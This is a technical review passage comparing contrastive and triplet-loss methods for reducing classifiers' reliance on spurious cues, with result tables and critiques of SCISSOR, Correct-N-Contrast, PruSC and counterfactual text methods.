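*SCISSOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) is the fullest test of the triplet loss. Yang et al. argue that a pretrained network already groups its inputs by meaning, and that a group can act as a cue if most of its examples have the same label. If nearly all food reviews on a website are positive, for example, a classifier may learn that food means "positive" and misclassify a complaint about ice cream. Yang et al. start from these groups rather than from a named cue such as a background.

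Their method, SCISSOR, first looks for such groups with Markov clustering. It measures the cosine similarity between all pairs of embeddings and rescales the similarities into the probabilities of a random walk from example to example. Squaring the matrix of probabilities gives the probabilities for two steps of the walk. Raising each entry to a power and rescaling again strengthens the likely steps and weakens the others. After enough repetitions of both operations, the matrix splits into blocks, and each block is a cluster. Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci then sort the clusters into those with a balanced mix of labels and those without.

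Each anchor from an unbalanced cluster gets three companions. Suppose the anchor is a positive review of a bakery:

- The intermediate example has the same label and the same cluster, such as a positive review of a café.
- The positive has the same label but comes from another cluster, such as a positive review of a sofa.
- The negative has the other label.

These four examples form four triplets. Three of them separate the labels in the usual way, using the negative review as the triplet's negative. In the fourth, the café review is the negative, so minimizing the loss pushes the bakery review to be closer to the sofa review than to the café review.

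That request can't be met throughout a large cluster, but it has a useful effect. Take two large clusters of one class, and let $d$ be the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. Averaged over anchors from both clusters, the distance to the positive $p$ exceeds the distance to the intermediate example $i$ by

$$\overline{d(a,p)}-\overline{d(a,i)}=\tfrac12\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the clusters' mean embeddings, computed after scaling every embedding to length 1. This is never negative. The average loss therefore cannot fall below the margin, which is 0.2 in SCISSOR, and it reaches the margin only when the two means coincide. The fourth triplet pulls the means of the clusters together, which leaves a linear head little to tell them apart by.

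The pretrained encoder stays frozen throughout, and the triplets train a single added transformer layer that remaps the encoder's embeddings. As the embeddings move, new unbalanced clusters can form, so SCISSOR alternates between clustering and training until a standard statistic shows that the embeddings no longer tend to cluster. It then freezes the added layer and trains a head with cross-entropy.

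Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci also trained the layer with an ordinary triplet loss that uses only the labels. They tested three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA 3.2) and three image networks (ViT, Swin and DINOv2), all from 2024 or earlier. The language models classified sentences as formal or informal (GYAFC) and reviews as positive or negative (Yelp). The image networks distinguished lungs with pneumonia from healthy ones and recognized letters (Not-MNIST).

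| Task | Network | Original classifier | Plain triplet loss | SCISSOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GYAFC | BERT | 70.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| GYAFC | RoBERTa | 73.7% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| GYAFC | LLaMA | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.5% |
| Yelp | BERT | 81.2% | 88.6% | 90.7% |
| Yelp | RoBERTa | 75.8% | 87.7% | 87.8% |
| Yelp | LLaMA | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.2% |
| Chest X-rays | ViT | 72.4% | 82.1% | 83.9% |
| Chest X-rays | Swin | 84.5% | 86.6% | 88.7% |
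| Chest X-rays | DINOv2 | 68.9% | 72.9% | 73.6% |
| Not-MNIST | ViT | 88.9% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Not-MNIST | Swin | 92.7% | 91.0% | 92.7% |
| Not-MNIST | DINOv2 | 85.4% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

Most of SCISSOR's improvement comes from the plain triplet loss, which adds 3.9 points on average across the twelve cases. SCISSOR's use of clusters adds another 1.1 points, less than the roughly two points Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci claim. With k-means, a simpler clustering method, the clusters add only 0.3 points. The plain loss made no difference to LLaMA on GYAFC, made it slightly worse on Yelp, and lowered the accuracy of Swin and DINOv2 on Not-MNIST. Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci suggest that pulling all examples of a label together can create new unbalanced clusters.

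It's hard to say how much of the 3.9 points is due to the loss, because the triplet networks also have an extra layer and the comparison doesn't include a network with that layer trained with cross-entropy. In some cases, methods without a triplet loss did about as well. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for features that predict the label equally well in different parts of the data, raised BERT on Yelp to 87.3%. Logit correction, which adjusts the classifier's outputs to balance the influence of majority and minority groups, raised ViT on the X-rays to 82.7%, slightly more than the triplet loss did.

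The test also differs from Waterbirds. Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci train on the unbalanced clusters and test on the balanced ones, after cutting both sets to the same size and evening out the labels. They report plain accuracy on the balanced clusters, not worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background gets the minority images wrong. In SCISSOR's split, the complaint about ice cream would tend to stay in the training set with the rest of the food cluster. The test examples come from other regions of the embedding, where the shortcut may not predict any label. The split therefore measures how well a classifier generalizes to regions without label skew, which is easier than resisting a cue that points to the wrong label.

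The need for a remedy can still be considerable. BERT's score on GYAFC fell about 20 points from test examples in its own unbalanced clusters to those in balanced ones, compared with 3 points after training on balanced clusters. LLaMA's score fell by almost nothing, so any remedy has little room to improve it.

It is unclear what the clusters represent. Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci compared them with topics found by a separate model, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The reported values reach 2.44, so they are presumably percentages, which would mean the clusters barely match the topics. The clusters also come from each network's own embeddings, so BERT and LLaMA probably had different splits, and their rows in the table are not strictly comparable.

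### Do the networks look at the right thing?

Another way to compare losses is by which part of an image the network uses. Arrighi and colleagues trained networks from scratch with cross-entropy, SupCon and the triplet loss, and drew heatmaps of the regions that influenced each prediction. One of their datasets, ImageNet-S50, contains photographs in 50 classes, each with a mask outlining the object, so they could check whether the most important point on the heatmap lay on the object.

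| Loss | Classification accuracy | Top point on the object | Share of the heatmap on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.2% | 0.84 ± 0.37 | 0.63 ± 0.26 |
| SupCon | 85.9% | 0.85 ± 0.36 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |
| Triplet loss | 82.6% | 0.67 ± 0.47 | 0.55 ± 0.27 |

Arrighi and colleagues call the agreement with the masks inconclusive because the spreads are so large. That is fair for SupCon and cross-entropy, whose scores are close and switch order under a second heatmap method, but it is too cautious for the triplet loss. Each heatmap's top point is either on the object or not, and a yes-or-no score that averages 0.84 always has a standard deviation of 0.37 across images. The spreads therefore measure how much images differ and reveal little about the precision of the averages. With 500 test images, each average would have a standard error of about 0.02, and the triplet loss would be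 clearly worse than the other two. Its network was also the least accurate, which may partly explain its lower score.

None of these results directly measures reliance on a cue. ImageNet-S50 has no planted correlation, and the networks trained on it differed in augmentation as well as loss. The SupCon network trained on images with distorted colours, blurring and random conversion to grey, while the cross-entropy network trained only on cropped and flipped images.

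*Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tests how much networks depend on the surroundings when they identify individual jaguars. It uses photographs of 31 jaguars from the Brazilian Pantanal. Given one photograph, the network must find others of the same animal, which a person can do by its coat pattern. Each test photograph has two edited versions, one with only the jaguar and one in which an image generator has painted vegetation over the jaguar. The metric is mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the right jaguar's photographs come first in the search results. The ratio of background-only mAP to jaguar-only mAP is lower for networks that depend less on the surroundings.

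The table covers one encoder, MiewID-MSv2, which had already been trained on many wildlife species. ArcFace is a form of cross-entropy with a margin between classes. The SupCon variant uses hyperbolic (curved) space and adds terms for image quality and mirrored images.

| Further training | Jaguar only, mAP | Background only, mAP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.292 | 0.151 | 0.516 |
| ArcFace | 0.472 | 0.148 | 0.314 |
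| Hyperbolic SupCon variant | 0.658 | 0.128 | 0.195 |
| Triplet loss | 0.531 | about 0.07 | 0.136 |

The contrastive losses have the lowest ratios, but all three kinds of further training used cut-out jaguars with no background. The networks couldn't learn a link between a jaguar and its surroundings from these images, so the low ratios may be due more to the cut-outs than to the loss. With ArcFace, the background score hardly changed, and the ratio fell only because the network became better at recognizing jaguars.

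The triplet network also did poorly on whole photographs, where its mAP was 0.088, well below the 0.297 of the encoder without further training. A network that ignored the background would do about as well on whole photographs as on cut-outs, so this one's score seems to have been lowered by backgrounds absent from its training. Even that is uncertain, because for a related encoder Rueda-Toicen and colleagues report the triplet network's score on whole photographs as 0.134 in one table and 0.510 in another.

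They also tried to correct a second shortcut. Many networks treat a photograph and its mirror image as almost the same, although a jaguar's left and right flanks have different patterns. Adding a term to the triplet loss that pushes the two images apart raised the average background ratio over six encoders from 0.298 to 0.407. Making this shortcut harder to use thus went with more reliance on the background, much as Robinson and colleagues' harder negatives traded colour for shape.

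### Why the results differ

The strength of the correlation explains much of the pattern on Biased-MNIST, where SupCon's advantage is large above 99.5% and disappears at 99%. But the number of images that break the correlation falls as the correlation rises, so these experiments can't separate the two effects. Neither explains why SupCon gained nothing on Waterbirds, which has 240 minority images, almost as many as Biased-MNIST has at 99.5%. A bird's shape is harder to learn than a digit, and Waterbirds has only two classes, which weakens the influence of rare cross-cue positives and hard negatives on SupCon.

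A contrastive loss has less to improve when the encoder is pretrained. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, the pretrained network's errors came mainly from the head, which a contrastive loss does not train. A network that learns digits from scratch can gain more from a better training signal to the encoder. LLaMA's results are consistent with this, since its embeddings already worked almost as well for the balanced clusters as for the unbalanced ones.

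Normalization may also matter. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for classifying sounds from a few examples, found that background noise mainly affected the length of the embedding, while the sound to be recognized determined its direction. Classifiers that compared only directions were more robust to changed backgrounds. SupCon also compares only directions, so a cue stored in the length doesn't affect its loss. But the usual linear head and Zhang and colleagues' head both take the embedding before normalization, so they could still use such a cue. Whether image encoders trained with SupCon store cues in the length is an open question, because *SpurAudio* compared classifiers on top of the encoder, not the losses that train it.

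Tuning is the hardest factor to rule out. SupCon's 62.3% on Waterbirds is ten points below Liu and colleagues' figure for ERM. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues' ERM figure is within a point of Zhang and colleagues', so the 13.8-point gain there is less likely to come from a weak baseline. SupCon might also do better if tuned separately, since Zhang and colleagues ran it as a variant of their own method, probably with settings that suited that method.

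### Robustness to noise is a different property

SupCon's reputation for robustness comes largely from tests of something other than spurious correlations. Arrighi and colleagues credit supervised contrastive learning with resisting adversarial attacks (tiny pixel changes chosen to cause an error) and with recognizing inputs unlike the training data. Barbano and colleagues cite Khosla and colleagues to support their own Biased-MNIST result, but Khosla and colleagues tested robustness on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded photographs.

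A classifier can pass all of these tests and still depend on a cue, such as water. A lake fills much of the picture, so random noise won't hide it, and a few small changes to the pixels may not either. A waterbird on land would not register as an unfamiliar input, because both the bird and the forest are common in the training set. In Arrighi and colleagues' own noise test, SupCon's heatmaps were steadier than cross-entropy's but no more reliably on the object. After slight noise was added to ImageNet-S50 images, the similarity of SupCon's heatmaps to the originals was 0.61, against 0.38 for cross-entropy, on a scale where 1 means identical.

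Making training robust to wrong labels can harm minority groups. *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise* (2025) describes earlier methods that use the learned embeddings to refine uncertain labels, and notes that few studies offer theoretical guarantees for supervised contrastive losses under label noise. If the embedding groups pictures by background, a waterbird in a forest will have mostly landbirds as neighbours. A method that refines labels using those neighbours would change the waterbird's correct label to landbird, removing one of the few examples that could have taught the network to rely on the bird instead of the background.

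## Can a better choice of positives and negatives remove the cue?

At a 95% correlation, only about one random triplet in twenty penalizes a network for using the cue. One remedy is to pick such triplets on purpose. But cue labels are usually missing, so several methods guess which images share a cue and build their pairs from the guesses.

### How Correct-N-Contrast finds its pairs

Correct-N-Contrast, from Zhang and colleagues, trains two networks in sequence. The first is an ERM classifier trained briefly or with a strong weight penalty, so that it relies on the cue and doesn't memorize the exceptions. If it labels a gull in a forest as a landbird, the forest was probably the reason, so its prediction for each training image serves as a guess about the background.

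In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues took the guesses from the first network's embeddings rather than its final outputs. They grouped the embeddings into as many clusters as there are classes and gave each cluster the class name that best fitted the labels. In a preliminary check on Waterbirds, these cluster names matched the backgrounds more closely than the outputs did.

The second network then trains on pairs that depend on both the label and the guess:

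- A positive has the anchor's class but a different prediction from the first network.
- A negative has a different class but the same prediction as the anchor.

In the main experiments, its loss weights SupCon at 0.75 and cross-entropy at 0.25, and both terms train the encoder. There is no projection head, because the aim is to remove the cue from the embedding itself.

### One batch of birds

On Waterbirds, each anchor has 17 positives and 17 negatives. The loss also uses one of the positives as a second anchor with negatives of its own, so a batch has 68 images. If the guesses match the backgrounds, a batch that starts from a mallard on a lake looks like this:

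| Images | Example | First network's prediction | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | Mallard on a lake | Waterbird | 17 |
| Waterbirds on land | Gull in a forest | Landbird | 17 |
| Landbirds on water | Sparrow on a lake | Waterbird | 17 |
| Landbirds on land | Sparrow in a forest | Landbird | 17 |

The mallard is pictured on water, so its positives are the waterbirds on land and its negatives are the landbirds on water. The gull is pictured on land, so its positives are the waterbirds on water and its negatives are the landbirds on land. In both cases only the negatives share the anchor's background, so every comparison penalizes reliance on the background.

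The two-feature encoder from the earlier examples shows how strong this penalty is. All 17 positives have the same similarity $s_p$ to the anchor, and all 17 negatives have the same similarity $s_n$, so the loss for one anchor is

$$\log 17+\log\bigl(1+e^{(s_n-s_p)/\tau}\bigr).$$

At a temperature of 0.1, an encoder that represents only the background has a loss of 22.8, and one that represents only the bird has a loss of 2.8. With plain SupCon on a batch of 40 images, the losses of two such encoders differed by only 2.

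The penalty fades quickly, though, as the background's share of the embedding shrinks. When the background takes up half of the embedding's squared length, the loss is 3.5, and when it takes up a quarter, the loss is within 0.0001 of the minimum. Plain SupCon continues to shrink a small remaining cue by evening out the similarities of same-cue and cross-cue positives, but that effect is absent here because every positive is cross-cue. The pairs therefore stop the background from dominating the embedding but do little to remove it completely.

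The batch also contains equal numbers from all four groups, whereas a random batch of 68 would contain, on average, less than one waterbird on land. The cross-entropy term uses the same 68 images, so it also trains on balanced groups. Some of the method's success could therefore come from this balance rather than from the contrastive loss.

### A bound on the gap between groups

Zhang and colleagues justify their method with the alignment loss, the average distance between embeddings of same-class examples that differ in the cue. The classification head is linear, so it gives similar outputs for images with similar embeddings. If the embeddings of waterbirds on land are close to those of waterbirds on water, the two groups' average losses can't differ much.

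The theorem makes this precise for one class $y$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}}(y)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}(y)\;\le\; B\,C_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(y)\;+\;\max_g\, C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k/\delta)}{n_g}}.$$

The left side is the gap between the loss of the class's worst group and the average loss of the class. On the right side,

- $B$ limits the size of the head's weights, and so how far apart the outputs for two nearby embeddings can be;
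- $C_1$ limits how fast the loss changes with the output;
- $C_2$ is the largest value the loss can take;
- $k$ is the number of groups in the class, and $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$.

The first term follows from the argument about nearby embeddings. The second accounts for the chance that a group's training images are unrepresentative, and it is larger for smaller groups.

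For waterbirds, $k$ is 2 and the smaller group has 56 images. With $\delta=0.05$, the second term is

$$C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log 40}{56}}\approx 0.73\,C_2.$$

For error rates, where $C_2=1$, the theorem allows a gap of 73 percentage points even when alignment is perfect. That is more than three times the gap of about 22 points that the ERM network of Liu and colleagues had between its accuracy on all waterbirds, weighted by the training shares, and its accuracy on waterbirds on land. Reducing the bound's second term to 0.05 would take about 11,800 images in the smallest group.

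Part of this comes from the constants. The sharpest form of the same inequality, which uses each group's own size, gives about 0.24 instead of 0.73, which is still slightly more than ERM's actual gap.

A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the network was fixed before the training images were drawn, when it actually trained on those images and may have memorized them. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network was 40 points less accurate on new images of waterbirds on land than on the 56 it had trained on, but the proof allows a gap of at most 36 points for a group of this size. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect that alignment helps, and whether it does has to be measured.

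Alignment alone is also not enough, since an encoder that maps every image to one point is perfectly aligned but useless. The theorem limits only the gap within a class, so the average loss must also be low. A version of the theorem that covers all classes together multiplies the average loss by one over the rarest class's share, a factor of 4.3 for Waterbirds.

### Results beside Just Train Twice and Group DRO

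The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets, from Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

| Dataset | Just Train Twice | Correct-N-Contrast | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.8% (89.3%) | 88.5% (90.9%) | 89.9% (92.0%) |
| CelebA | 81.5% (88.1%) | 88.8% (89.9%) | 88.9% (93.9%) |
| CivilComments | 69.3% (91.1%) | 68.9% (81.7%) | 69.8% (89.0%) |
| Colored MNIST | 74.5% (90.2%) | 77.4% (90.9%) | 78.5% (90.6%) |

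Correct-N-Contrast comes close to Group DRO on all four datasets without training labels for the cue. It beats Just Train Twice most clearly on CelebA, by about seven points. On Waterbirds it leads by 4.7 points in this table, but by only 1.8 against the 86.7% that Liu and colleagues reported for Just Train Twice, their own method. On CivilComments it has no advantage, and its average accuracy is more than nine points lower.

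The second network is also slow to train on large datasets. On CelebA it took 32 hours on one graphics processor, compared with three hours for the first network. On Waterbirds, the two took 1.8 and 1.5 hours.

With true cue labels instead of guessed ones, Correct-N-Contrast reached 90.1% on Waterbirds, 89.2% on CelebA and 80.6% on Colored MNIST. Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 0.9 points over Group DRO. Most of that comes from Colored MNIST, where the gain is 2.1 points but results varied by several points between runs. On the two photographic datasets, the gain is at most 0.3 points. When the groups are known, comparing examples seems to work about as well as reweighting them.

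### Does alignment explain the gains?

Zhang and colleagues also relaxed the rule for negatives while keeping the rule for positives. The table shows worst-group accuracy, alignment loss, and the mutual information between the embedding and the cue. The last two are in units of 0.1, and lower is better for both.

| Dataset | Negatives | Worst group | Alignment loss | Information about the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
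| Waterbirds | Other class, any prediction | 82.2% | 6.22 | 1.60 |
| Waterbirds | Same prediction, any class | 86.1% | 6.67 | 0.16 |
| Waterbirds | Other class, same prediction | 88.5% | 6.02 | 0.02 |
| CelebA | Other class, any prediction | 79.2% | 3.45 | 2.38 |
| CelebA | Same prediction, any class | 75.0% | 3.37 | 2.13 |
| CelebA | Other class, same prediction | 88.8% | 3.00 | 1.45 |

The full rule performs best on both datasets, but most of its improvement over plain SupCon comes from the choice of positives. On Waterbirds, cross-cue positives with negatives from any background raised worst-group accuracy by about 20 points, and restricting the negatives to the anchor's predicted background added another six.

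Differences in alignment match the accuracy results less well. On Waterbirds, negatives with the same prediction gave worse alignment than negatives from the other class (6.67 against 6.22) but higher worst-group accuracy (86.1% against 82.2%). On CelebA, too, the choice with worse alignment had higher worst-group accuracy, although the lower accuracy varied by almost six points between runs.

Zhang and colleagues ran a more telling test by training on the alignment loss directly. They replaced the contrastive term with the distance between anchors and positives, which cut the alignment loss on Waterbirds from 6.02 to 2.16. The published table gives this variant a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% and an average of 82.3%, but a worst group can't be better than the average, so the two figures are probably swapped. If so, worst-group accuracy fell by about six points even though alignment improved.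 The embedding's information about the background also rose from 0.02 to 3.27.

One reason may be that alignment loss depends on scale. If an encoder halves the length of every embedding and the head doubles its weights, the alignment loss halves and no prediction changes. In the theorem, $B$ doubles to compensate, but the raw alignment figures do not include $B$. Distances within a class are also hard to interpret without the distances between classes, which only the negatives increase. On Waterbirds, information about the cue tracks worst-group accuracy better than alignment does, though not perfectly.

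Removing information about the cue without regard to class also works badly. Zhang and colleagues tested an adversarial method that trains the encoder so that a second network can't tell which background an image has. The method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 37.4%. When 95% of waterbirds are on water, an embedding that reveals the type of bird also reveals a good deal about the background, so hiding the background conflicts with classifying the bird. Using pairs within a class avoids this conflict.

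### How much comes from balanced batches?

The missing experiment is training with cross-entropy alone on Correct-N-Contrast's batches. Indirect evidence suggests that the batches matter a great deal. A competing method, Predictive Group Invariance, penalizes differences between the predictions for inferred groups of the same class. When Zhang and colleagues ran it with ordinary batches, it reached 51.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. They then gave it batches built like their own and reported 79.5% in their main comparison. In Joshi and colleagues' benchmark, ordinary training on batches balanced with true group labels reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and 88.6% on CelebA, nearly the same as Correct-N-Contrast.

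On Colored MNIST, however, the contrastive term seems to help. Raising its weight from 0.2 to 0.8 increased worst-group accuracy from 70.4% to 77.4% with the same batches. A run with the weight at zero would make the trend more convincing.

On Waterbirds, adding a projection head lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.5% to 82.4%. Training the encoder first and then fitting a head to the frozen embeddings gave 84.0%. When Zhang and colleagues left the encoder unfrozen while fitting the head, ordinary fine-tuning on the skewed data undid the contrastive training and brought back a gap similar to ERM's.

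### When the guesses are wrong

To test how much the guesses matter, Zhang and colleagues started with the true colours in Colored MNIST and replaced a growing share of them at random. The same corrupted labels determined which images Just Train Twice repeated. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Share of cue labels replaced | Just Train Twice | Correct-N-Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
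| 1% | 70.2% | 76.5% |
| 10% | 53.8% | 61.3% |
| 25% | 43.6% | 53.2% |

Correct-N-Contrast holds up better, but it still loses 27 points at 25% noise. Small amounts of noise do so much damage because real exceptions are rare. The training set has about 48,000 digits, of which at most 240 break the correlation. Replacing 1% of the labels with a random choice among the five colours makes about 380 ordinary digits look like exceptions, which is more than the number of real ones. At 25%, only about one in forty supposed exceptions is real. That is still several times the share in the whole training set, which may be why both methods stay far above ERM's 0%.

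Errors in real guesses are not random. Using guesses instead of true labels lowered performance by only 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA. Zhang and colleagues report that the first network identified the cue with 94.7% accuracy on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA. High accuracy doesn't guarantee usable pairs, however. A network that classified every bird in the Waterbirds training set correctly would also match the background 95% of the time, but it would provide no usable pairs because no waterbird would have the prediction "landbird". The network has to get the exceptions wrong, and overall accuracy on skewed data is a poor measure of whether it does.

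Zhang and colleagues therefore choose the first network by the gap between its average and worst-group accuracy on a validation set with cue labels. They also use that set to choose the second network, as Liu and colleagues do for Just Train Twice. For Waterbirds, the validation set contains 1,199 images, a quarter as many as the training set.

### Cues that a network learns late

Guessing from mistakes works only if the network learns the cue well before the class feature. Joshi and colleagues tested this assumption with a dataset called SpuCoSun. Its four classes are kinds of scene, and the cue is an object added by an image generator. For instance, most recreational scenes contain sports equipment. In the fast version, the equipment is always a golf ball. In the slow version, it may be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, so networks take longer to learn the cue. The scenes are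 otherwise identical. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | How it finds groups | Fast cue | Slow cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Doesn't use groups | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | First network's errors | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | Clusters of outputs early in training | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | Split on which the first network is least consistent | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group balancing | True labels | 64.4% | 69.9% |

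With the slow cue, Just Train Twice lost almost eight points and SPARE four, while group balancing gained more than five. So the slow cue is easier to resist for a method that knows the groups, but harder for most methods that must infer them. Joshi and colleagues found that the methods that infer groups placed more of the minority images in the majority groups. A network that learns the cue slowly already uses some of the scene early on, so its errors no longer identify the exceptions. Group inference still helps, since even Just Train Twice stays well above ERM. Joshi and colleagues did not test Correct-N-Contrast, but its first network also relies on the assumption that errors identify the exceptions.

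The gap between average and worst-group accuracy was also larger on datasets with more groups. Averaged over the methods in the benchmark, it was at most 5 points with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and 18 with sixteen. Methods with true group labels also struggled, so poor guesses are only part of the cause. Correct-N-Contrast is further limited because its guess can take only as many values as there are classes, so a single guess can't represent two cues, such as the background and a nearby object.

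### Pairs from clusters

*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) introduces PruSC, a method that needs no cue labels, even for validation. PruSC starts from a fully trained ERM network. Such a network may classify almost every training image correctly, leaving few errors to learn from, but its embeddings can still reveal the cue. When Le and colleagues sorted CelebA embeddings into eight clusters, on average 97.3% of the faces in a cluster shared its most common gender. This is far more than expected by chance, since 58% of the faces are women.

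PruSC builds its pairs from the clusters. A positive has the anchor's class but comes from another cluster, while a negative comes from the anchor's own cluster and can have any class. A mallard on a lake may have a pelican on a lake as a negative, although both are waterbirds, much as SCISSOR sometimes uses a review with the same label as a negative. Le and colleagues allow this because the clusters are also about 97% pure in class, so negatives of another class are scarce. Requiring negatives to have a different class lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA. The similar variant of Correct-N-Contrast, whose negatives share the anchor's prediction but can have any class, had done well on Waterbirds but not on CelebA.

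Unlike Correct-N-Contrast, PruSC does not retrain the encoder on these pairs. It freezes the network's weights and learns which of them to delete. Each weight gets a score $\pi_i$ for how strongly to keep it, and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}}+\alpha\sum_i\pi_i+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}.$$

The middle term encourages deleting weights, so a weight is kept only if it helps with classification or with breaking up the clusters. About half of the weights remain. They are then adjusted by a few rounds of ordinary training on a small balanced set, typically a tenth of the data. That set has the same number of images from each class, drawn evenly from the clusters, and includes every image that lies in a cluster dominated by another class.

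The table compares worst-group accuracy on three datasets. In ISIC, the task is to tell cancerous skin lesions from harmless ones. The cue is a coloured patch that appears in almost half of the harmless cases and none of the cancerous ones.

| Method | Cue labels | CelebA | ISIC | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 49.7% | 34.4% | 74.9% |
| PruSC | None | 89.7% | 75.1% | 82.5% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 88.7% | 59.0% | 87.0% |

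The ISIC result is the most striking, because the worst group, cancerous lesions with patches, doesn't occur in the training data. Le and colleagues pasted patches onto images of cancerous lesions to test this group, and had to give Group DRO artificial training examples of it. On Waterbirds, PruSC improves on ERM by less than eight points.

Le and colleagues point out that methods that use the Waterbirds validation set have an advantage, because waterbirds and landbirds in that set each appear equally often on both backgrounds. When they retrained only the head on a class-balanced sample of training images, worst-group accuracy was 75.5%. They cite 92.6% for the same procedure with validation images. Correct-N-Contrast benefits less because it uses the validation set only to choose between models, but a method without cue labels would not normally have a set balanced across backgrounds.

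An ablation on CelebA with a smaller network separates the parts of PruSC:

| Version | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 89.6% |
| Deletes weights without the contrastive loss | 41.8% |
| Skips the final training on the balanced set | 43.7% |
| Keeps all weights and trains them on the balanced set | 78.9% |
| Same, with the contrastive loss added | 67.4% |

The balanced set alone brings worst-group accuracy to about 79%, and using the contrastive loss to choose which weights to delete adds roughly ten points. But the same loss does harm when it trains the weights directly. Le and colleagues suggest that the small balanced set can't support both goals at once. The result supports using cluster-based pairs to decide which weights to delete in a network that has already learned the class feature, but not as a general replacement for SupCon's pairs.

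PruSC can be used without knowing what the cue is, but the cue must shape the clusters. Whether it does depends on the data and the network. Yang (2024), in *Label Efficient Group Robustness via Out of Distribution Concept Curation*, warns that GEORGE, an earlier method that runs Group DRO on clusters, works well for coloured digits but much less well for faces. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy was 76.4% on Colored MNIST and only 54.9% on CelebA. PruSC does well on the same faces, perhaps because it uses more clusters and doesn't treat each one as a group. With fewer than eight clusters, its results on CelebA were unstable and generally low. Le and colleagues used eight throughout, so users can run the method without cue labels, but showing that eight is enough required a dataset with known groups.

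Clusters could in principle capture several cues at once. Le and colleagues tested PruSC on six CelebA attributes, including gender, beards, lipstick and age, without giving it information about any of them. For the groups formed by hair colour and beards, worst-group accuracy rose from 42.3% to 89.6%. For hair colour and age, it fell from 88.2% to 82.0%. Many of these attributes are correlated, as gender and beards are, so the six tests are not independent.

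### Counterfactual pairs for text

Both methods search the dataset for an example with the right class and a different cue. When such examples are very rare, editing the anchor can create one instead. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this for sentiment classification by deleting words. In its example, the cue is the word "and", which correlates with positive ratings in a set of film reviews more strongly than "excellent" does.

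Take the sentence "The salads at Carl are so disgusting." Deleting "Carl" should leave the embedding almost unchanged, while deleting "disgusting" should change it a great deal. If $s$ is the sentence, $s_{\text{cue}}$ the version without its cue words and $s_{\text{cause}}$ the version without the words that cause the sentiment, the contrastive term is

$$\text{sim}(s,s_{\text{cause}})-\text{sim}(s,s_{\text{cue}}),$$

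where sim is cosine similarity between embeddings. The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would contradict its stated aim and is presumably a misprint. Training adds this term to cross-entropy. The negative isn't an example of the other class here, only a sentence with its sentiment removed.

Deciding which words are cues is the difficult step. Cheng and colleagues first train an ordinary classifier and collect the words that it associates most strongly with each class. For a positive word, let $p_1$ be the estimated probability that a sentence is positive with the word, and $p_0$ the probability without it. The usual measure is the causal effect, $p_1-p_0$, but other positive words can mask it. For example, "excellent" changes little in a review that also contains "marvelous". In a set of book reviews, the average effect of positive words was 0.547 when the rest of the sentence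 contained as many positive words as negative ones, and 0.239 when it contained three more positive words than negative ones.

Cheng and colleagues use two other quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that a positive sentence would stop being positive without the word. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a negative sentence would become positive with it. Their formulas simplify to

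$$\text{PN}=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1},\qquad \text{PS}=\frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

Words with a high weighted sum of the two count as causes, and the rest as cues. Treating the top 20% as causes worked best.

Judging by the formulas, the probability of necessity appears to do little to solve the masking problem. Suppose that deleting "excellent" from a glowing review lowers the probability of a positive label from $p_1=0.95$ to $p_0=0.80$. The causal effect is 0.15, and the probability of necessity is only slightly higher, at 0.16. The probability of sufficiency is more useful because the method averages it over negative sentences, which contain fewer positive words to mask the effect.

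The formulas also assume that a word never pushes the sentiment in opposite directions in different sentences. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that "not", "never" and "hardly" break this assumption. For example, "excellent" is positive in most reviews but not after "not".

The method was tested by training models on one kind of text and testing them on another, using food reviews, film reviews and a set of short sentences from film reviews. Across six such transfers and three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT), accuracy was on average 2.0 points higher than with ordinary training and 0.9 points higher than with TarNet, which ranks words by their causal effect. The gains over ordinary training ranged from 0.1 to 4.9 points.

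These gains are difficult to compare with those on Waterbirds because the tests measure average accuracy on new kinds of text, without separately measuring accuracy on sentences that break a correlation. Cheng and colleagues varied the weight of the contrastive term only between 0.5 and 1.5, so the experiments don't show what the pairs add to cross-entropy.

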